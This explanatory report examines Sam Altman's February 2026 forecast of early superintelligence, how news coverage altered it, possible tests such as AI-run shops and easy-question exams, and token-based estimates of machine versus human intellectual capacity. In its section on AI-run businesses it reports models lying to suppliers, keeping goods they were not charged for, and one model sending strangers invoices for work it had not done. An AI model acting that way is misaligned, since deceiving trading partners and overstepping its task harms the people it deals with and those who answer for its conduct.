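# Sam Altman's February 2026 forecast of early superintelligence within a couple of years

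## What Altman said in New Delhi

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 19 February 2026, in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said that the world may be only a couple of years away from early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI that does intellectual work better than the best people. He also said that by the end of 2028 there could be more intellectual capacity inside the world's data centres than outside them. In a public interview the next day, he said that AI was heading for a faster takeoff than he had first expected and that the world was not prepared.

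Altman was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. In late 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It wanted more freedom to raise capital and build infrastructure, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

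Altman was speaking at a summit that ran from 16 to 20 February, the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first held in the Global South. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as a decisive turn from theoretical hazards towards spreading AI's benefits. The summit's motto translates as "welfare for all, happiness of all", and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in an interview published as PMINDIA's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* (2026) that his government had deliberately framed the event around impact and fair outcomes. The Tribune (2026) listed the heads of Altman's main competitors, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the expected guests.

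Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most valuable intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI defines it slightly more strictly in its charter, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is the level above AGI. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff of a few months would give governments almost no time to react, while one of twenty years might feel like ordinary technological change.

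In the forecast, "intellectual capacity inside data centres" roughly means the amount of useful thinking that the chips there can produce by running AI models. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A company first trains the model on enormous amounts of text, then runs it to produce answers, a stage called inference. Both stages use compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres hold by the thousand.

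### The keynote of 19 February

Altman's speech lasts just under eight minutes in the time-stamped transcript on Dailymotion, and the forecast runs from 1:03 to 1:43. A second transcript, in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), has the same wording for the forecast, although software garbled several other lines.

Altman began with the previous year's progress, especially in mathematics and physics, and with India's chances of leading in AI. He then turned to "early versions of true superintelligence". "On our current trajectory", he said, OpenAI believes the world "may be only a couple of years away" from them. "If we are right", he continued, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centers" than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong", but said that it "really bears serious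 consideration".

There are a lot of qualifications in those few lines, and they do different jobs.

Altman's phrase "on our current trajectory" makes the estimate depend on the recent pace of improvement. If superintelligence arrived late because chips ran short, a government intervened, or present methods stopped producing gains, he could fairly answer that the trajectory had changed.

Altman claimed only a possibility ("may be") and gave no probability, which is probably the biggest gap in his forecast. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could honestly say the same sentence, and so could someone who thinks it is nine in ten.

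The phrase "early versions" makes Altman's forecast weaker than it may first appear. He went on to say that a superintelligence would do a better job of running a major company than any executive, "certainly me", and would do better research than the best scientists. But he said it would be capable of these things "at some point on its development curve", without saying that the early versions would be. On a strict reading, OpenAI could announce an early superintelligence in 2028 that cannot yet run a company.

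Altman's 2028 sentence is conditional on the one before it, so anyone who wants to know how likely he made the 2028 outcome sound has to combine two uncertain steps: that early superintelligence comes in about two years, and that, if it does, machine capacity exceeds human capacity by the end of 2028. A listener who gives each step even odds would put the chance of both at one in four. The 2028 outcome could also happen without superintelligence, if a very large number of merely competent AI systems together had more capacity than humanity, but Altman did not discuss that case. If "a couple of years" means exactly two, early superintelligence would come in February 2028, which leaves only about ten months for the second step.

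Altman qualified the whole forecast with "We could be wrong." He presented it as OpenAI's belief, using "we," and switched to "I" only to say that it deserves serious consideration.

Altman still committed himself more than he had to. He could have said "a couple of years" and "superintelligence," but he added "only" to stress how near the date is and "true" to make clear that he meant more than a very good chatbot. He described a near and drastic possibility and said that his company believes in it, but he declined to say how strongly.

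Most of the remaining six minutes went to what OpenAI thinks should happen in the meantime, which Altman set out as three core beliefs.

The first is that wide access to AI, which he called democratization, is the only fair and safe path, while centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He said some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", but he rejected that trade. He also said that people will probably need superintelligence to help work out how to govern access to it fairly. This is circular, since somebody has to control the system while it gives that advice, and Altman did not say who would.

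The second belief is that safety depends on society's resilience as well as on the work of AI companies. Altman said that the companies still have hard technical problems to solve in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but that no lab "can deliver a good future on their own". (Digital Watch's transcript garbles this line into a remark about a world without safety worries; the Dailymotion version is clear.) He gave the example of very capable biological models, which he expects to be openly available. Some of them could help people create new pathogens, so society as a whole needs a defence.

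His third belief is that the future of AI will not unfold exactly as anyone predicts, so many people need a say in it. This adds a further, broad hedge to the forecast, and Altman told the audience to remember that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong". He listed questions that nobody yet knows how to think about, including a superintelligence aligned with a dictator, new kinds of war between countries, and whether societies will need new social contracts. His practical answer was iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing each stronger system to the public in turn so that society has time to get used to it. He said this had worked "surprisingly well so far".

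A two-year timetable may conflict with iterative deployment, because society needs time to absorb each step and gets less of it as the steps come faster. Altman did not address this in the keynote. He said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong to avoid one catastrophic failure, which for him is permanent totalitarian control. He also said that the world urgently needs regulation and safeguards, and may need an international body like the one that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

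### The Express Adda interview

Altman spoke in New Delhi on Friday 20 February at Express Adda, a series of public interviews held by The Indian Express, a national newspaper (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, 2026). Anant Goenka of the newspaper interviewed him. The audio edition, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), appeared four days later and lasts fifty minutes, which is shorter than the video. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* is the most useful account of his wording because it gives video timestamps for most of its quotations, the last at 55:26.

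Altman's most widely repeated remark came in answer to a question from Goenka about a safety researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, the rival company that makes the AI model Claude. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog post from the same day, Goenka described the researcher as someone who had decided that safety work was hopeless and wanted to write poetry. The post does not name the researcher, but the description fits Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic earlier that month with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma planned to study poetry, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. The blog's phrase "safety chief" overstates his role, since he led one team, the Safeguards Research Team. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter drew roughly a million views in 48 hours.

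In VibeCodeHQ's version, Altman replied that the part of it he agreed with was "the inside view at the companies" of what is about to happen. The Decoder reports that he then said the world is not prepared, that "we're going to have extremely capable models soon" and, at 38:45, that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". He called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

Altman was answering a question when he said the world is not prepared, and a headline that reports only the remark changes its meaning somewhat. He was agreeing with part of a critic's view, about what people inside the labs can see coming. He did not agree that safety work is hopeless, and VibeCodeHQ quotes him as saying in the same interview that all the serious labs are "very committed to getting safety and alignment right".

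Altman also did not say how much faster he meant by "faster than I originally thought". He gave neither the length of takeoff he had once expected nor the length he expects now. He uses "takeoff" loosely too. Eight months earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) had written that "the takeoff has started". If a takeoff begins at roughly human-level AI, AGI should already have existed in June 2025, yet in New Delhi he still described it as close. He seems to use "takeoff" for the whole period of rapid progress, including the part before human-level AI.

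Altman distinguished AGI from superintelligence. A little over two minutes after the takeoff remark, he said that AGI is "pretty close" (41:07), and then that superintelligence is "not that far off" (41:53). According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview, he was correcting Goenka, because he had put superintelligence, not AGI, a few years away. He argued that AGI is close because systems can already do new research, build complex software and do some of the work of doctors and lawyers, and that people have got used to it. Krasnova, in *"I'm not a pessimist." Sam Altman on white-collar jobs*, also reports that he placed superintelligence a few years off and AGI quite close. The change from "a couple" of years on Thursday to "a few" on Friday is not good evidence that his forecast shifted, because Krasnova's article is a machine translation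 and Stellar Moments was paraphrasing.

Altman expected superintelligence soon because of the faster takeoff, which The Decoder connects to OpenAI's use of its own AI to speed up its research. He did not expect daily life to change as quickly. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he said society has more inertia than people in the AI industry assume, so the change will come more slowly than they predict but will be huge in the end.

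Altman was firmer in the interview than in the keynote, and vaguer about dates. He said "It's going to be a faster takeoff" without a "may" or an "if", but "not that far off" could cover a wide range of dates. The forecast's only calendar date, the end of 2028, comes from the prepared keynote, where he attached conditions to it.

### How reports changed the claim

*Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) keeps Altman's "early" and "could" in its headline but changes the date. Altman gave 2028 as the date for his forecast about the balance of intellectual capacity, and only "a couple of years" for superintelligence itself. The two dates are less than a year apart, so the distortion is mild, though it turns a loose estimate into a deadline. The article also misquotes Altman, writing "may reside" where he said "could reside" and leaving out "if we are right".

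A more serious mistake is to confuse AGI with superintelligence. CIOL (2026), an Indian technology site, opened its report by saying that Altman had "outlined a near-term path to artificial general intelligence", and further down gave a two-year projection for early superintelligence, as if the two were the same thing. Altman did not mention AGI in the keynote, and only the host who introduced him used the term in that session. "AGI in two years" is a much weaker forecast, because a system on a par with ordinary professionals would fulfil it. It also conflicts with what Altman said the next day, when he put AGI less than two years away.

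MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) quoted the 2028 sentence almost exactly, but started at "By the end of 2028" and left out "If we are right". Without those words, a conditional statement reads like an unconditional prediction.

*Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes both sentences with their conditions intact, but introduces the second by saying that within two years the world's intellect "will live inside data centers, surpassing the intelligence of most humans". This changes Altman's "could" to "will". It also turns a claim about total intellectual capacity into one about individual systems. A data centre might hold a great deal of capacity even if no single system in it was more intelligent than most people. Outlook Business stays closer to the speech than most, keeping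 "may", "could" and the admission that the projections might be wrong, but its opening sentence joins the two halves of the forecast with "and" where Altman said "if".

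## What would count as early superintelligence

Altman gave examples of what a superintelligence could do but never set a threshold, so anyone scoring his forecast has to choose a test. By December 2026, AI had arguably passed the easiest reasonable test but was far from passing the hardest.

### Candidate tests

Altman gave two examples in the keynote, running a major company and doing research, and in both he compared the AI with the very best people, a far higher bar than an average professional. In Digital Watch's transcript, he joined the two with "or", so it is unclear whether a system that could do only one would qualify.

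The chief-executive example is hard to test. A company usually has one chief executive at a time, and nobody can rerun the same years with a different one. Profits also depend on luck, the market and what the previous chief executive left behind. To show that an AI was better than any executive, someone would have to put it in charge of many large companies for several years and compare them with similar companies run by people. Boards seem unlikely to agree to that before the end of 2028, so an AI might have the ability without anyone being able to prove it.

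Research is easier to check, because experts can examine a proof or an experimental result whoever produced it. But the best scientists are also good at deciding which problems are worth years of work. A system could solve every problem people gave it and still be poor at choosing problems itself.

Altman had suggested a different test five months before New Delhi, in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. He said that within another couple of years it would become very plausible for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would "start to feel like" something people could properly call superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

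This test depends on what "cannot" means. If it only means that people needed a machine, computers passed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. If it means that people could never have made the discovery, no result will ever pass, because nobody can show what mathematicians would have found in another hundred years. A sensible middle reading is that good researchers tried for a long time and failed, and that the AI supplied the main ideas as well as the labour.

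The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much stricter definition in his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but negotiated badly would not meet this definition, nor would one that was only slightly better than the best people at everything.

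*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper already classes some narrow systems as superhuman, including the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms everyone across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

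On this grid, Altman's phrase "early versions" could mean at least two things. An early superintelligence might be superhuman in several important fields and ordinary or worse in the rest. It could, for example, transform mathematics and still be unable to run a shop. Or it might be capable of superhuman work in nearly every field but make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Such a system could produce a better company strategy than any executive and then ruin the company by placing a huge order for the wrong part. Altman did not say which he meant, so someone defending his forecast in 2028 could count either kind as fulfilling it.

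### Can AI run a business?

Nobody has published a trial in which an AI runs a major company. The nearest evidence comes from AI-run vending machines, small shops and tiny online businesses. Most of it comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by taking one action after another.

The work began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine. Each task was easy, but the runs were long. Backlund and Petersson wanted to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal over a long period. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had suggested that this was what AI workers lacked. The models' performance often got worse as the runs went on.

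Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later and harder version, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine's spot. The run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers want refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

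OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score in September 2026, with an average of $15,515 in the bank at the end of the year. Until then, the record had risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. At that rate, the best model at the end of 2028 would finish the year with about $38,000. That would be a good result for one vending machine, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the model could run a company with fifty thousand employees.

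The ranking also does not follow general ability very well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422 on average, less than half as much as the company's Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and cost $104 a run in fees to OpenAI, against $810 for Astra. Subtracting those fees reduces Astra's lead to less than $400.

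Some of the models made their money partly by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had plainly made the number up. In a real company such habits would bring lawsuits, so the bank balances probably overstate how well the cheating models would do. GPT-6 Astra, however, earned the most and never lied.

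Trials with real goods started badly and then improved. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees ordered through Slack. Anthropic explained that the agent had to keep notes on its balances and cash flow because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. According to The Decoder, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for almost nothing.

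For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which is close to Altman's own example. Anthropic wanted it to push Claudius to perform better and gave it a tool for setting targets. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though Seymour Cash had trouble asserting its authority. The shop became profitable. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the office vending machine had become almost boring, adding, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

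He may be right about the vending machine. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents made all the business decisions. But the agents had customers in the building and could pay Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves.

Agents have done much worse when they had to attract the public. Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. The shop loses money too, although its staff are satisfied, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which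 reposts a local news report, includes the words "No Customers".

In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone had to remind Luna of the lateness policy it had written, as Stan (2026) describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out, and Luna has trouble doing anything without a prompt, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Needing prompts would matter more in a chief executive than in a shopkeeper, because much of a chief executive's job is noticing things nobody has brought up.

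The newest trial also comes closest to starting a company. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the strongest public models each thought up and ran five online businesses with real money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web host and the ability to take card payments. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and they banned unsolicited messages to strangers and products that a customer could get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

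All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it sold nothing and spent little. It applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned customers away. Claude Fable 5.2 found things that strangers would pay for, such as funeral programmes printed the same day and energy reports for builders, but lost the proceeds on advertising. Faisal reports that about 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

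These results are weak evidence against the models, since most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and Faisal mentions no group of human founders working under the same rules. A trial three months earlier, with fewer restrictions, had a more worrying result. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices immediately. Another model did nothing for more than 40 hours in a row.

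*AutoVend* (2026) lists several larger simulations built in 2026, covering a supermarket, a single online store and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. None comes close to Altman's example of a major company, which has regulators, factional disputes and decisions that take ten years to show results. On the evidence so far, AI can manage a vending machine about as well as a person can, but cannot yet run a café at a profit, a much simpler task than running a major company.

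### Breadth and reliability

If early superintelligence means a system that is brilliant but unreliable, someone has to measure the unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, does so with questions that people find easy. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, and each group consists of a starting question and three close variations. One question requires counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. To qualify, a starting question had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge and embarrassing for a top model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in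 four attempts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer every variation in a group correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each of the five could solve every group when allowed several tries, so they have the ability but use it inconsistently.

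Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 5% of the time. An agent doing real work can notice and fix many of its mistakes, so it will not fail nearly that often. But a chief executive makes a long chain of decisions, and some are hard to undo.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the 86%. The researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong, so the exam is little evidence of how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. People also make careless mistakes, probably including some on 544 questions about mugs and neon signs, so perfect consistency is a stricter standard than human competence.

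Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did on text. So these systems have a specific weakness in visual perception, more than a general lack of common sense. Results from SimpleBench, a text-only test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, support this conclusion. Nine ordinary people averaged 83.7% on it, and its makers have now crossed out the claim on their website that this beat every model.

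Models also perform unevenly at professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

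Whether current AI systems count as early superintelligence depends on the test. By December 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so there is a fair case that it passes Altman's test of making discoveries that people cannot make on their own. It clearly fails his chief-executive test, and it fails Bostrom's test by a wide margin. It may even fall short of AGI, which is usually expected to come before superintelligence. Superintelligence in the narrow sense could therefore arrive while AI is still mediocre at office work.

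### Three tests for the end of 2028

Anyone who wants to hold Altman to his forecast should choose a test before the date arrives. The three tests below are practical, but their exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and none comes from Altman.

| Test | Meaning of "early" | What an assessor would look for at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Superhuman in some fields | AI has solved problems that defeated experts for years, in mathematics and in at least two experimental sciences. People posed the questions and checked the answers, but the main ideas came from the AI. |
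| Management | Able to do the job in Altman's own example | AI has run several companies of at least a few hundred employees for a year or more, with people rarely overruling it. These companies have done better than similar ones under experienced executives, after paying for the AI and without breaking the law. |
| Breadth and reliability | Superhuman in nearly every field, with few basic errors | Judges who do not know who did the work prefer the AI's to that of leading specialists in at least nine out of ten professional fields. The same system gets at least 99% of question groups on a test like Humanity's First Exam right every time, including those with pictures. |

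## How to measure intellectual capacity inside and outside data centres

Altman's claim about the end of 2028 compares only two totals, the intellectual capacity inside data centres and the capacity outside them, so an assessor can check it without deciding whether any system is a superintelligence. But in his New Delhi remarks Altman gave no unit for either total, and the answer depends mostly on the unit. Machines may already have caught up with people if capacity means words produced, but if it means work done, they will probably catch up between late 2028 and 2033.

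### Altman's own arithmetic

Altman had made a similar comparison on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025, in a passage transcribed in MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*. He supposed that an AI company's best models generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that each of the world's 8 billion people produces about 20,000. On these assumptions, humanity produces 160 trillion tokens a day, 16 times the company's total. Altman expected a single company's models to pass humanity's total, and later to produce ten times and then a hundred times as much.

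He apologised for these numbers as he gave them, calling them "horribly rough", the human figure probably "totally wrong", and the whole thing "a really silly comparison". He still thought it gave a sense of how much of the "intellectual crunching on the planet" happens in brains and how much in machines.

His human figure is quite good if it counts only the words people say and write. Thompson (2026), a writer who tracks the output of AI companies, took an estimate of about 13,000 spoken words a day from a 2024 study of 2,197 people and added 3,000 for writing, including typing. At 1.33 tokens a word, that makes about 21,000 tokens a day per person and 176 trillion a day for the world.

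Words are a bad measure of thinking. A mathematician can spend all day on one lemma and write forty words, while someone in a call centre says thousands. Altman's comparison also favours the machines, because many models now write out long chains of working before they answer. Those tokens count towards the machines' total, but the thinking people do before they speak or write isn't counted.

At tenfold growth a year, one company would close the 16-fold gap in about fourteen months, in early 2027. At threefold growth it would take two and a half years, until mid-2028. That would fit the date Altman gave in New Delhi, although he did not explain there how he arrived at it.

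### From tokens to digital workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to include thinking by converting AI output into digital workers. One digital worker is an amount of output equal to what one person produces in a working day.

Denain and colleagues first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a day, once from the hardware and once from usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, for running its models. In practice, those could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. On the usage side, ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' software that runs on the model,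 that makes 20 trillion tokens. They settled on 19 trillion, nearly twice Altman's figure.

To convert tokens into workers, they used a figure of around 380 words a minute for the speed of human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers. But this assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a person's, and there is no particular reason why it should be. GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a human translator uses in thinking, but it needs many more than a person does for other tasks.

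Another estimate uses the number of tokens a model needs to finish a job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day would match the output of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

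Combining both conversions, Denain and colleagues reached a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (The post's abstract still gives a figure in the tens of millions, so they seem to have lowered their estimate.) They stressed that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, since the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

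The task conversion is the better of these for judging Altman's claim because it depends on finished work. But it is also biased, because METR's tasks are in software, where AI is unusually strong. If a model cannot do a job at all, no number of tokens is enough.

A cruder method is to count hours. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines an AI worker as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month. It estimates that the world had enough computing power for only 6.8 million such workers in early 2026. Each would write about 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, which is within the range from METR's tasks. OpenAI measures its own agents' work in a similar unit, the agent-workday, which is eight hours of one agent's running time.

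In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) reached much larger numbers by estimating AI chip production from 2025 through 2027. They based the estimate on projected shipments of fast memory, because its supply currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Agents running today's best models day and night on those chips would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion, more than twice the number of employed people in the world.

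Measured only in hours of work, Altman's claim could come true ahead of schedule if the data centres open on time and the agents run on cheap models. If the agents run on the best models, the world's workforce would still work 5 to 26 times as many hours as they do. Li and Bye also acknowledge that an hour of an agent's time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's.

### A worked example

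On 2 June 2026 Altman spoke at "Intelligence at Work", an OpenAI event for business customers, according to the Miami Herald. He said that six and a half years earlier the heaviest user at OpenAI had used 100,000 tokens a month, and that the same amount was now "about the per capita average in the world", as The American Bazaar quotes him.

A monthly total of 100,000 is about 3,300 a day. If a person's daily total is *G* times that, and use grows *g*-fold each year, machines reach parity after log *G* / log *g* years. Based on the speed of thought, *G* is 240,000 / 3,300, or about 72. If use triples each year, machines reach parity log 72 / log 3, or 3.9, years after June 2026.

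| What counts as a person's day | Tokens a day | Growth needed | Parity at 3× a year | Parity at 10× a year | Yearly growth needed for parity at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken and written | 20,000 | 6× | early 2028 | early 2027 | 2× |
| Thought during working hours | 240,000 | 72× | spring 2030 | spring 2028 | 5× |
| Tasks, if the model needs few tokens | 800,000 | 240× | mid-2031 | autumn 2028 | 8× |
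| Tasks, if it needs many | 8 million | 2,400× | mid-2033 | autumn 2029 | 20× |

The world's capacity to run models has been growing roughly threefold a year, and the number of tokens in use roughly tenfold. Altman's claim passes easily if intellectual capacity is measured in words. If it is measured by thought or by tasks, the claim requires growth well above threefold a year for two and a half years.

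Altman's starting average looks too low. Google alone was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Thompson's list of company disclosures. That is about 390,000 per person on Earth, four times Altman's average for all AI companies together. The newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 1.6 million per person per month, which is sixteen times his average.

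The most likely explanation is that the larger totals include tokens that models read, such as those in web pages and documents, and that Altman meant only the tokens that models write. He might also have left out some uses, such as the automatic summaries in Google Search. It is unclear from the reports of his remark whether either explanation is correct.

If models read eight tokens for every one they write, a ratio that Epoch AI has used for ordinary questions, Exponential View's total implies that they wrote about 6,000 tokens per person per day in early 2026. Thompson's ratio of three to one implies about 13,500. From those figures, threefold growth would bring parity with human thought in late 2028 or the first half of 2029, instead of spring 2030. Parity with spoken and written words would fall between mid-2026 and early 2027, so it may already have happened.

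The tokens that models read could also be counted, since people read and listen at work too, but repeats should not count as new reading. An agent on a long job passes the same files through the model again at every step. According to 01.me, providers store the results of the first pass, so each repeat costs them almost nothing. If the repeats were included, machines would match human thought by about mid-2027, even at threefold growth.

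The table's figure for human thought is too high in one respect, because it counts all 8 billion people, including babies, as full-time workers. Counting only the roughly 3.6 billion people with jobs would bring each parity date forward by about nine months at threefold growth, or four months at tenfold. But people also think outside work. Counting sixteen waking hours instead of eight would double the figure and delay parity by seven or eight months at threefold growth, nearly cancelling the first correction.

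### How much the chips could produce

Chips eventually limit how fast AI use can grow. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could have produced at the end of 2025. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

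A chip running a model first reads the whole input at once, at a pace set mainly by how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, it has to fetch the model and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on memory speed. The amount to fetch grows as the conversation gets longer. Emberson and Sevilla calculated how long each stage should take in theory, compared the results with 111 test runs of a closely related model, and cut their estimate for a rack of 72 chips by more than a third.

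The estimates range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, mostly because the length of the input varies. The high end is for everyday questions with 8,000 tokens of input, and the low end is for agents with 128,000. Divided among the world's population, this is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

They also found that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while various signs of demand were growing about tenfold. If use grew tenfold a year from Altman's figure, it would reach about 38 million tokens per person per month by the end of 2028. Capacity growing 3.4-fold a year would by then be between 6 million and 275 million tokens per person per month. That would be more than enough if people mostly asked short questions, but far too little if they mostly ran agents on long jobs. So the tenfold column of the table is least believable for the kind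 of work the task conversion measures.

Another measure ignores actual use and estimates what the chips could do if they all ran AI agents. At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips could generate about 5,300 tokens per person per day on long inputs. Adding the other 60% of the world's computing power raises this to about 13,000, on the generous assumption that older chips are just as efficient. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so it is reasonable to convert tokens into work at GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work.

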